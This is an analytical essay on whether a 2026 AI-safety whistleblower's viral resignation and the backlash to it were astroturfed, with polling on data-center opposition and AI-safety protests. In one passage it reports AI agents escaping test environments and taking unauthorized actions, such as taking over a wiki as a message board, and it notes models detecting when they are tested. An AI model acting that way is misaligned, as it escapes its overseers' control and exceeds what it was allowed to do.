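Until September 8, almost nobody outside a small circle of AI safety advocates had heard of Coxon, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), a ChinaTechNews profile. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI, then four months at Anthropic. In his post, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

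The post had over 115 million views by the next day (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), over 150 million by September 10 (Forlini, 2026) and 173 million by September 25, so about two-thirds of those views came in roughly the first day. X counts how often a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw it. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for marketing professionals, describes a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive that came out together with the post. Coxon gave interviews to Axios, *Wired* and *Time*, and by September 9 he had a Wikipedia article, according to Gizmodo.

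Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Dozens of members of the US Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and he, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed developing ways to pace AI, as more than a thousand employees had done in July's open letter. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had gained more salience with the public in a week than in the previous year. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, so the finding doesn't show what they think should happen.

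The criticism began almost as quickly. Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the episode a long-prepared "psy op", although he also endorsed pacing. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, published September 10 on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, Stauffer (2026) pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. The Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, asked how someone who had spent at most five months at the company had become a whistleblower.

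By September 25 the White House had reposted the Pentagon account's slogan against effective altruism. At about the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

### Why this warning spread

Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this resignation drew so much attention. The question bears on the charge that the attention was staged. The safety movement's donors, organizations and forums were already in place for the earlier resignations, and if they could produce such attention at will, they would probably have done so before.

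The news had changed, however. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) counted three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorized actions. In the latest, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. The takeover became public only a few days before Coxon resigned, although OpenAI seems to have known about it for months. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue", so he had no wish to exaggerate the incidents.

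These incidents were a common shock that made a frightening post from an insider more believable to people with no connection to any safety group. Coxon's post was then a common shock that gave people who disliked the safety movement a reason to say so. One would expect sharp rises in both kinds of post even with no organizers on either side.

Johnston describes the first rise as a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept a view to themselves state it once they see others doing so. The July letter fits this explanation because it shows that many employees already held the concern two months earlier. The same process could explain part of the backlash, since some people may have kept quiet about effective altruism until the White House attacked it.

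### The charge that safety groups staged the warning

Goertzel, who has both a financial and a philosophical interest, makes the fullest version of this charge. His debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira covered his case for accelerating AI, the AI projects he works on and the economy of a related cryptocurrency token.

Most of Goertzel's evidence is about Coxon's background. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks nonprofits' money, says he received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship program at Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna nonprofit. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip", because the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public. He also notes that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice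 group that Open Philanthropy funded, has long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

He concludes from this that Coxon was a committed member of the movement who joined the companies with his opinion already formed and deliberately timed his departure. The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The ChinaTechNews profile reports that Coxon discovered Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of AI with its own goals, while at school in Oxford, roughly a decade before he resigned.

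But he had read the book some years before the fellowship and the scholarship, which counts against the idea that a patron gave him the belief. At most, the scholarship helped him work on a subject that already interested him. A $20,159 grant in 2022 is also a poor explanation for a resignation four years later that cost him shares in one of the world's most valuable companies.

Coxon's history does make his alarm weaker evidence about AI. Someone who arrives without an opinion and leaves frightened has probably seen something frightening, while someone who was already worried may have seen very little that was new. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. He also reported that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them, a factual claim others can check.

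Both sides also oversimplify his finances. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" its valuation, as he put it. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would benefit if frightening claims about AI raised the value of the whole industry, but lose money if regulation slowed it. Leaving before his shares vested is good evidence that he wasn't acting for money, but weaker evidence against a planned campaign, since campaign organizers would also prefer a spokesman who had visibly given something up.

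Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, looked at the post's first minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show it. He found that the accounts of "AI doomers" had amplified it and that these people shared funders such as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also found that Sanders's bill came out at about the same time. He called the post the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation".

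An AI researcher's followers are mostly people interested in AI, and those who fear it would be the first to repost a warning. These reposts were almost as likely without a campaign as with one, as were the ties of the people who organized July's letter. The resignation's closeness to the bill is equally weak evidence of a campaign, because legislators proposed so many AI measures in 2026 that a resignation in almost any month would have fallen near one.

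The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has sympathized with the safety side since the fight over SB 1047, replied in his newsletter Obsolete that no astroturf campaign can get over 100 million views in a day. If one could, he argued, the AI industry would have a much better image. That is too strong, because a message can spread genuinely after a staged launch, as India's scripted hashtags showed. The view count is evidence that the message interested people, but not of how it was launched.

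### What the PR firm may have done

The most specific allegation appeared on September 24 in Pirate Wires, a technology publication whose founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm Peter Thiel co-founded. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the article's summary to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. In it, unnamed sources said DEY., a public relations firm representing many prominent AI safety figures, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with any third-party organization. One source with "direct knowledge" also said DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at times that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

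The summary includes no response from Coxon or DEY. It also doesn't give the dates of his denial or of the firm's first work for him. If DEY. offered to handle his calls after the post had spread, an earlier denial could have been true when he made it. If the firm was already planning the launch, the denial was false, and readers would have good reason to trust his other statements less.

The claim about Soares matters more because it would mean that somebody outside Anthropic knew the date in advance. But it rests on a single unnamed person. Soares is an author and campaigner who gives many interviews, so an overlap could be a coincidence. If he had interviews in one week out of three, and would almost certainly have had them in a planned launch, the overlap alone would have a likelihood ratio of about 3. A document showing that DEY. booked the interviews because of Coxon would be much stronger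 evidence.

There was certainly some planning, because Coxon or someone helping him must have spoken to *The Wall Street Journal* before September 8 for it to prepare an exclusive about his resignation. Whistleblowers have obvious reasons to contact the press early, including the risk that their former employer will describe events first.

None of this would show that someone manufactured Coxon's belief. That would require evidence that a person or organization had persuaded him to claim a fear he didn't have, or paid him to resign. A firm that finds an interview slot for a frightened man has helped with publicity. Viewers who thought he was acting alone could still have been misled, which would be a failure of disclosure.

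### The charge that the industry staged the backlash

Johnston spent the weeks after the resignation collecting posts that attacked people who warn about AI. With help from AI tools, he searched X for chosen keywords, gathered over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do) and arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation.

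Johnston plotted how often the accounts used each line and made a heat map of which accounts posted on which subject each day. All nine lines had been around for a long time, and use of each spiked immediately after the resignation and Amodei's essay. He thinks the essay explains the sudden interest in METR.

Many of the busiest accounts had ties to organizations with a stake in the outcome. He lists Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action (the nonprofit that David Sacks backs), Alliance for the Future (a dark money group opposed to regulation), Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House and Innovation Council Action. The critics say they were exposing a paid influence campaign by the safety side.

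One of these networks has a record that makes suspicion reasonable. Obsolete reports that in spring 2026 Johnston found Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister nonprofit, paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear industry critics. Leading the Future said an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement. Johnston and the reporter Taylor Lorenz later linked Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to take opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted violent messages in the voice of someone terrified of AI.

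Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes how one such investigation began. In April, someone using the name Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode and said he wrote for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email included the headline of an article that Chen supposedly hadn't written yet. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who concluded that AI had probably written it.

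This record raises the prior odds that the same network would hide its part in a later campaign, but it isn't evidence about the September posts themselves. Johnston, who campaigns against the same companies, did much of the work on all these cases, so they are less independent than four separate reports would be.

### How choosing the accounts chooses the answer

Johnston selected accounts because they had posted the message, so his data can show who was loudest among those he found, but not what share of all critics had industry ties. Suppose 10,000 accounts criticized AI safety that month, and 100 of them belonged to people with industry ties who posted 50 times each because politics is their job, while the other 9,900 posted twice each.

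| How an investigator measures the critics | Share with industry ties |
|---|---|
| All accounts | 1% |
| All posts | 20% |
| The 100 busiest accounts | 100% |

Each figure is correct, but an investigator who studied only the busiest accounts would conclude that the whole backlash came from the industry. The middle figure may best reflect what readers saw, though weighting accounts by their followers would change it again.

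The nine categories have a similar problem. Johnston drew them up while watching the backlash, so arguments that became popular in September were more likely to get a category than arguments that faded. This makes it much less surprising that all nine rose together.

He also didn't compare the reaction to Coxon with reactions to other stories. Political groups, podcasters and White House staff react to most big stories in their field within hours. Nobody can tell whether their reaction to Coxon was unusual without knowing how the same accounts behaved after, for example, the Hugging Face breach in July.

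The accusers on the other side made the same mistakes with much less data. Thayer studied the first accounts to amplify one post and had no other viral resignation to compare it with. Goertzel investigated one man's past because the man had become famous. If he had examined a random group of employees who feared AI, he might have found that many had read the same book and received similar grants, and that nearly all had stayed in their jobs and said nothing.

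### Critics with nothing to sell

Johnston's most useful finding, and the one that fits his accusation least, is that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties. These included the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

The "cult" charge is also older than the backlash. The philosopher Émile Torres called effective altruism a dangerous cult in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), repeating an argument from a December 2025 article. Torres depends on paid subscribers and objects to the movement partly because it is close to Anthropic, a criticism that is nearly the opposite of what an AI company would want to pay for. Lorenz, who had exposed Build American AI's influencer campaign, accused Coxon of "doomer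 posting". Coxon told *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", since the companies' own chief executives had said similar things.

Criticism continued after the September surge, past the point when a short campaign would have ended. On November 9, AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described a movement still answering accusations of alarmism and cult-like behavior. Two weeks later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued from the socialist left that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Both articles may have been written because the White House had made the subject prominent, so they are weaker evidence of independent judgment than Torres's article from the year before.

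Williams attacked effective altruists from the opposite direction to the White House. He wrote that they had become too friendly with AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he wanted "humanists" to lead instead. *AI Frontiers*, which published his article, is backed by the Center for AI Safety, an organization with money from Open Philanthropy, which is part of the movement he was attacking.

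### A study that could decide

Researchers could test both charges with the same design if they chose the rules before looking at the posts and applied them to both sides.

1. **Draw a random sample.** Start with all the accounts that posted about AI between, for instance, August and October, and pick from them at random. The number needed to estimate a share p within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is about 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e². To measure a 10% share to within two points, that comes to roughly 865 critics of AI safety, and the same number of people who spread the warnings.
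2. **Define a tie once.** Someone might count as tied if an organization with a position on AI regulation had paid them in the previous two years. Appearing on the same podcast would not count. People checking the ties should not know which side the account took.
3. **Compare a matched event.** The Hugging Face breach is a good candidate, because no PR firm could have scheduled it.
4. **Look for rare wording.** Count phrases that hardly anybody used before September, and discard any that came from a widely read post.
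5. **Establish the order.** Record who used each phrase first and whether later users followed that account. A phrase that appears within minutes among accounts with no visible connection suggests a private source.
6. **Follow the payments.** Check links in the posts for tracking domains such as Urban Legend's, and ask the people and firms involved for contracts.

For the matched event, a researcher would compare how much each group increased its posting:

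excess = (tied accounts' increase ÷ other accounts' increase after the resignation) ÷ (the same ratio after the matched event)

If tied critics posted six times as much as usual after the resignation and other critics four times as much, the September ratio is 1.5. If the July figures were three times and twice, the July ratio is also 1.5. Dividing the September ratio by the July ratio gives an excess of 1, which means the September reaction was normal for people who follow politics professionally. An excess of 3 would need explaining. The test would miss a campaign that was also running in July, so a second matched event from outside AI would help.

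For rare wording, a simple formula gives the number of matches to expect by chance. If N accounts choose their words independently, and each has a probability p of using a phrase, the expected number of matching pairs is

N(N − 1) ÷ 2 × p²

If 30% of people use a word, as might be true of "doomer", about 110 pairs among 50 accounts would share it by chance. For a phrase that one person in a thousand uses, the expected number of pairs is about 0.001. Finding even two or three such pairs would therefore be strong evidence of a common source. That source could be a newsletter or a public speech, so the next step is to check the order in which the accounts posted.

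Accounts with hidden owners are also difficult to classify. If "John Doomer" was run from the industry side, a study that classified accounts by their posts would have counted it among the people warning about AI. Researchers would need to report how their results changed when they removed accounts whose owners they couldn't identify.

Most of this work needs access to X's data, and step 6 needs cooperation or court action. Some of it could happen much sooner. Coxon could publish his agreement with DEY., if there is one, including its date and who paid. Leading the Future and Build American AI could list the contractors and commentators they paid in September.

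### Which charge has better support

| Test | Evidence that safety groups staged the warning | Evidence that the industry staged the backlash | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Weak. Coxon's interest in AI risk came years before any grant. | Moderate. The arguments were old, but Leading the Future had money to fight regulation a year earlier. | Backlash |
| Dependence | Thayer traced early amplifiers to a few shared funders. | A few rich donors pay for the main advocacy groups, but not for critics such as Torres. | Backlash, slightly |
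| Message | Colleagues agreed with Coxon in their own words. | Nine lines of attack rose together, as they might after any big story. | Backlash, slightly |
| Disclosure | Unnamed sources contradict Coxon's denial that he had outside help. | The groups Johnston names are known advocates, though Build American AI has a record of hidden methods. | Warning, if the sources are right |
| Independence | Weak. The agent incidents alarmed people with no tie to the movement. | Weak. Critics on the left and right had no known ties. | Neither |
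| Dissent | Weak. Anthropic's staff contradicted their employer's interests, and *AI Frontiers* published Williams. | Some. OpenAI's staff objected to their president's political gifts, but the groups he funded did not. | Backlash, slightly |

The evidence that paid advocates made up a large part of the backlash is stronger than the evidence that anyone paid for the warning. This is partly because Leading the Future and the White House oppose AI regulation openly, so their part in the backlash is easy to find and isn't astroturfing. The astroturfing charge would be much stronger if commentators who seemed to speak only for themselves turned out to have been paid.

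The disclosure question could quickly turn for or against Coxon. If he had a contract with DEY. dated before September 8 and paid for by a safety group, the launch would appear planned and partly hidden, and his denial would look dishonest. If the contract was dated a week later and he paid for it himself, Pirate Wires would have little evidence of anything beyond his hiring help to handle inquiries.

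## Data center opposition and AI safety protest

Attending a planning meeting or a march takes more effort than posting on X, and a crowd is harder to fake than a few hundred accounts. Two movements in the AI debate bring people out in person. One tries to stop the construction of data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. The other wants governments to pause or halt development of the most powerful AI.

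### How widespread the opposition to data centers is

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup modeled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant nearby, and that figure has never exceeded 63%.

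Other pollsters found somewhat less opposition. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 66% of 3,200 respondents opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported 61%, up from 49% in the spring, the largest change on any AI question in its surveys. In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported the lowest of the four figures.

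Part of the gap comes from the answer options. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did, while almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side.

| Poll | Oppose | Favor | Opposed among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 71% | About 25% | About 74% |
| University of Virginia | 66% | Under 20% | Over 76% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 61% | 14% | 81% |

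Many of these people know little about data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that few Americans say they know a lot about them. Kennedy's (2026) *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, for the Pew Research Center, found that many were unsure about or unfamiliar with them. When polls asked about SB 1047, lack of knowledge made the results change with how the pollster described the bill. But on data centers, four pollsters, none of them a campaign group, all found a majority opposed.

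The opposition also crosses party lines. Annenberg found 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed. Gallup found that majorities in every party group were opposed, though Democrats were more often strongly opposed (56%) than Republicans (39%). The Washington Times (2026) reported the two strong-opposition figures as the share of each party with a "not in my backyard" attitude, which would lead readers to think most Republicans had no objection.

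At local government meetings the opposition looks almost unanimous. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reported that 90% of the public comments at hundreds of meetings were negative. People who come to a meeting are not a random sample, and the effect of that is easy to estimate:

odds among comments = odds among residents × (opponents' chance of speaking ÷ supporters' chance of speaking)

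If three-quarters of residents with an opinion oppose a data center, roughly the share Gallup found, then opponents outnumber supporters 3 to 1. If opponents are also three times as likely to comment, the comments will run 9 to 1 against. That would be normal when the neighbors bear most of the burden.

### Groups, petitions and stalled projects

AI safety campaigners cite a count of more than 800 community groups in 49 states organizing against data centers by spring 2026, more than double the number three months earlier. That would mean over 400 new groups, or more than four a day, though some may be older groups that researchers had only just found.

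Campaigners also say that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Dollar totals are a poor measure of a movement's strength because one project can dominate them. Project Jupiter, a data center planned for Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is priced at $165 billion, more than the total for 2025. Projects are also delayed for other reasons. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of US data center projects planned for 2026 would face delay or cancellation, partly because electrical equipment was scarce.

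After a developer proposed a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, residents started a petition that more than 1,800 people signed, and the project ended. Campaigners say the petition stopped it. The petition probably mattered a great deal, since 1,800 people are a lot of voters in a small town, but the developer may also have given up because it couldn't get transformers or a power connection. The minutes of the town's meetings and the developer's correspondence would show how much each factor mattered.

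The sequence test fairly clearly shows that local opposition escalated before two of the national groups in this debate existed. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a "sharp escalation" in activism against data centers in the second quarter of 2025. Leading the Future was formed that August, and the national safety group that now does most to organize local volunteers dates from January 2026. Gallup finished its interviews on March 18, 2026, about a week before Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill to ban new data centers until Congress had regulated AI. The bill therefore can't have produced Gallup's result, though Sanders's earlier speeches may have influenced some people.

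### Is anyone steering it?

David Sacks said in 2025 that public distrust of AI was not organic, but he was talking about AI in general. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post by the protest group PauseAI, passed on worries from a private group chat, including whether foreign money was "propping up a social movement against the American AI industry". The commenter gave no evidence of such money and warned that the chat was hostile to calls for stopping AI research. Nobody seems to have published a grant record, contract or private message that shows a hidden patron behind the local groups.

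Outsiders openly help local opponents of data centers. The *About Us* page of Pull The Plug, a British group, says one of its campaigners follows existing fights against data centers and looks for ways to strengthen them. Sanders endorsed Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate for local office in Doña Ana County who opposed Project Jupiter. Transformer's guide says local activists are increasingly coordinating with each other. None of this is astroturfing, because the helpers use their own names.

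To test whether the local groups depend on outside funders, an investigator should start with environmental organizations and labor unions, which have far more money than the safety groups and their own reasons to oppose data centers. For a random sample of local groups, the investigator would record when the developer applied for permission, when residents organized, and when the first outside money arrived. If residents usually organized within weeks of an application, and outside money came later or never, then funders did not start most of the groups. Similar complaints about water and power prices would be weak evidence of a shared script, since data centers use a lot of water and electricity wherever they are built.

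Paid efforts on the industry side are better documented. Building the Future's election spending is on record with the Federal Election Commission. Residents of Doña Ana County received mailed flyers in which a smiling Hispanic woman promised hundreds of millions of dollars in investment and well-paid careers. A flyer like that is ordinary advertising if it names its sponsor. Five accounts' posts against Florida's data center bill looked scripted, but nobody has shown that anyone paid for them.

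According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, some child safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition once they realized that OpenAI was funding it. The brief item includes no response from OpenAI. The groups had evidently joined without knowing who was funding the coalition, which is a failure of disclosure even if they agreed with everything it proposed.

People can have their own reasons for supporting a data center, even when the industry spends money to promote it. In Gallup's follow-up survey, two-thirds of supporters mentioned economic benefits, and 55% mentioned jobs. Someone hoping for construction work has as good a reason to speak at a meeting as someone worried about their well.

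### PauseAI and other protest groups

PauseAI, the best-known AI safety protest group, is much smaller than the movement against data centers. It lists a protest outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023. Its members gathered outside OpenAI's offices in February 2024, the same month PauseAI became a registered foundation. It then held protests in 13 countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a larger set for the French summit in February 2025.

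PauseAI passes the sequence test, since volunteers were protesting in their free time before there was a foundation to collect donations. Its national chapters planned many of their protests together around government summits, and PauseAI announces this coordination.

Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, and the organizers called it a major step forward. A separate event, Stop the AI Race, took place outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple hundred, mostly white men. AI-generated coverage of the event included a picture of a dense crowd, so pictures of a protest are no longer good evidence of its size.

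PauseAI US has its own leadership. Its founder, Holly Elmore, wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that it had three staff members and a projected budget of $440,000 a year. She hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. PauseAI US runs workshops where members of the public write to legislators, and held them during the hearings on SB 1047. A legislator who received a batch of these letters would have been right to suspect an organizer, but the workshops were open to anyone and the writers were volunteers.

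Humans in Control was built more deliberately. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over in August. Its paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who recruit teams of their own. It hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. The organization came before most of its members, as with the AFL-CIO's campaign for Medicare. The better test is whether the volunteers keep going without staff, and Humans in Control says it is too early to tell.

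AI safety protesters do worse on the independence test than opponents of data centers. People who object to a noisy data center next door can judge much of the matter for themselves, while AI safety protesters mostly came to the cause through the same few writers. John Sherman, a Baltimore video producer who now runs a group that warns the public about AI, says he knew nothing about the subject until he read a 2023 magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mathematics teacher who co-founded PauseAI Australia mainly credits posts on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started. Neither man needed a grant to become worried, but their agreement with Yudkowsky adds little to the evidence that he is right.

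### Why extinction draws smaller crowds

The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, published a randomized, preregistered experiment in March 2026 that helps explain the difference in size. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38, while human extinction came last at 14.

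More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the experiment measured some action as well as opinion, but signing a petition is much easier than attending a march. The participants were also British, and they took part before the summer's security incidents, which may have made extinction seem less remote.

The comparison campaigners like to make between 1,800 signatures in Pennsylvania and 300 marchers in London has the same weakness, because signing takes a minute and marching takes a day. Comparing attendance at meetings would be fairer. The data center movement still looks stronger by that measure, since some towns have had to move hearings outdoors to fit everyone in.

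A local campaign also has advantages unrelated to how worried people are. The council votes on a known date, and a few hundred residents can change the result. The residents benefit directly if they win, while a PauseAI marcher is working for a benefit that everyone on Earth would share, and Olson expected few people to contribute in that situation.

A small crowd is weak evidence that the concern is fake, because many worried people don't act. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it is not yet extremely important to them. He works for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group that wants more people to act. When a PauseAI volunteer in Australia first met with a politician's staff, they told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He found this hard to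 believe, because surveys showed that about four in five people were worried, but he later decided that worried people mostly don't write letters. Elmore complains that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the strategy.

The experiment is also relevant to whether safety protest is staged, because a sponsor that only wanted an angry public would be unlikely to choose the message that moves people least. PauseAI Australia's co-founder says that when politicians or journalists bring up data centers, his group tries to steer the conversation back to extinction. Sticking to an unpopular message is fairly good evidence that those who do it believe the message.

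### The money that went elsewhere

In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) says that grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded one of the groups and uses the article, written with an anonymous coauthor, to appeal for donations, so Gates has a stake in the claim. The groups also wrote most of their own descriptions, which nobody independently checked. However, the few available figures support the claim. Redwood Research's $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving is about 80 times the annual budget of PauseAI US.

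Elmore says that Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in AI safety and now called Coefficient, declined to support pause advocacy in 2023. She accuses it of giving her false reasons because it "serve[s] Anthropic's interests". Coefficient's chief executive has since denied that it is an Anthropic foundation. One reader of her post offered the more ordinary explanation that people disagree about how well a pause campaign would work and how much safety research can achieve inside the companies.

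The street groups' lack of money is evidence against the charge that funders staged a popular movement. To illustrate with invented figures, if a funder with that plan would leave its street groups this poor 10% of the time, and a funder without it 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is one-seventh. That would lower a reader's suspicion from 20% to about 3%. But the groups' lack of money also fits Nirit Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim about a top-down movement, since patrons paid for researchers, fellows and think tanks and left protest largely to volunteers.

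The groups are less independent if a few donors could close them by withdrawing their money. Elmore says PauseAI US has many funders. PauseAI spends donations on volunteer stipends and small grants to local projects, so losing income would hurt, but some chapters could probably carry on unpaid. Humans in Control refuses money from the founders and top executives of leading AI companies but accepts gifts from the companies' other employees. If Anthropic's newly rich staff became its main donors, it would face the same conflict of interest as the research groups.

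Public concern doesn't seem to have followed funding either. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that messages about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Yet the Seismic Foundation, surveying more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that worry about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners were warning about it more often. The *Politico* poll then found widespread fear of extinction after the summer's security incidents. These surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't form a single trend. They fit better with the idea that events drive concern than with the idea that donors do.

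### Opposing a building is not fearing extinction

Half of the data center opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. According to The Washington Times, only 14% expressed negative views of AI in general. Since 71% of Americans were opposed, that is about 10% of the population, and only some of them would have been thinking of catastrophe. Safety advocates who treat the crowds at data center hearings as allies overlook these reasons, as do industry supporters who treat the crowds as victims of "doomer" propaganda.

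An open-ended question understates secondary reasons, because people tend to mention whatever comes to mind first. Many opponents could fear AI as well as the electricity bill. If 71% oppose a local data center and 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, as in the *Politico* poll, the overlap can't be smaller than

71% + 63% − 100% = 34%

At least about a third of Americans probably hold both views, though this estimate is rough because the two polls were six months apart. That much overlap would exist even if the views were unrelated, so it doesn't show that either one causes the other.

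The same mixture exists inside the protest groups. PauseAI Australia's co-founder estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. PauseAI's membership count would therefore overstate how many people joined because they fear superintelligence.

Politicians have already started to separate the two causes. When Sanders announced the data center bill, he spoke at length about the danger to human existence. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer calls safety advocates "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and quotes the commentator Anton Leicht's warning that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and will win when the aims conflict. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks safety advocates have to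 join such coalitions anyway, because Congress will listen to whichever organized groups show up. He regards jobs, surveillance and data centers as symptoms of the same unaccountable power that worries people who fear extinction.

Leicht and McCoy disagree partly about whether voters drawn in by one issue will go on to support the other. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about extinction risk from AI and about a local data center, then asking the data center's opponents whether they would still object if it used no local water and raised nobody's bills. Safety advocates could fairly count as their own only those who still objected and gave AI itself as the reason.
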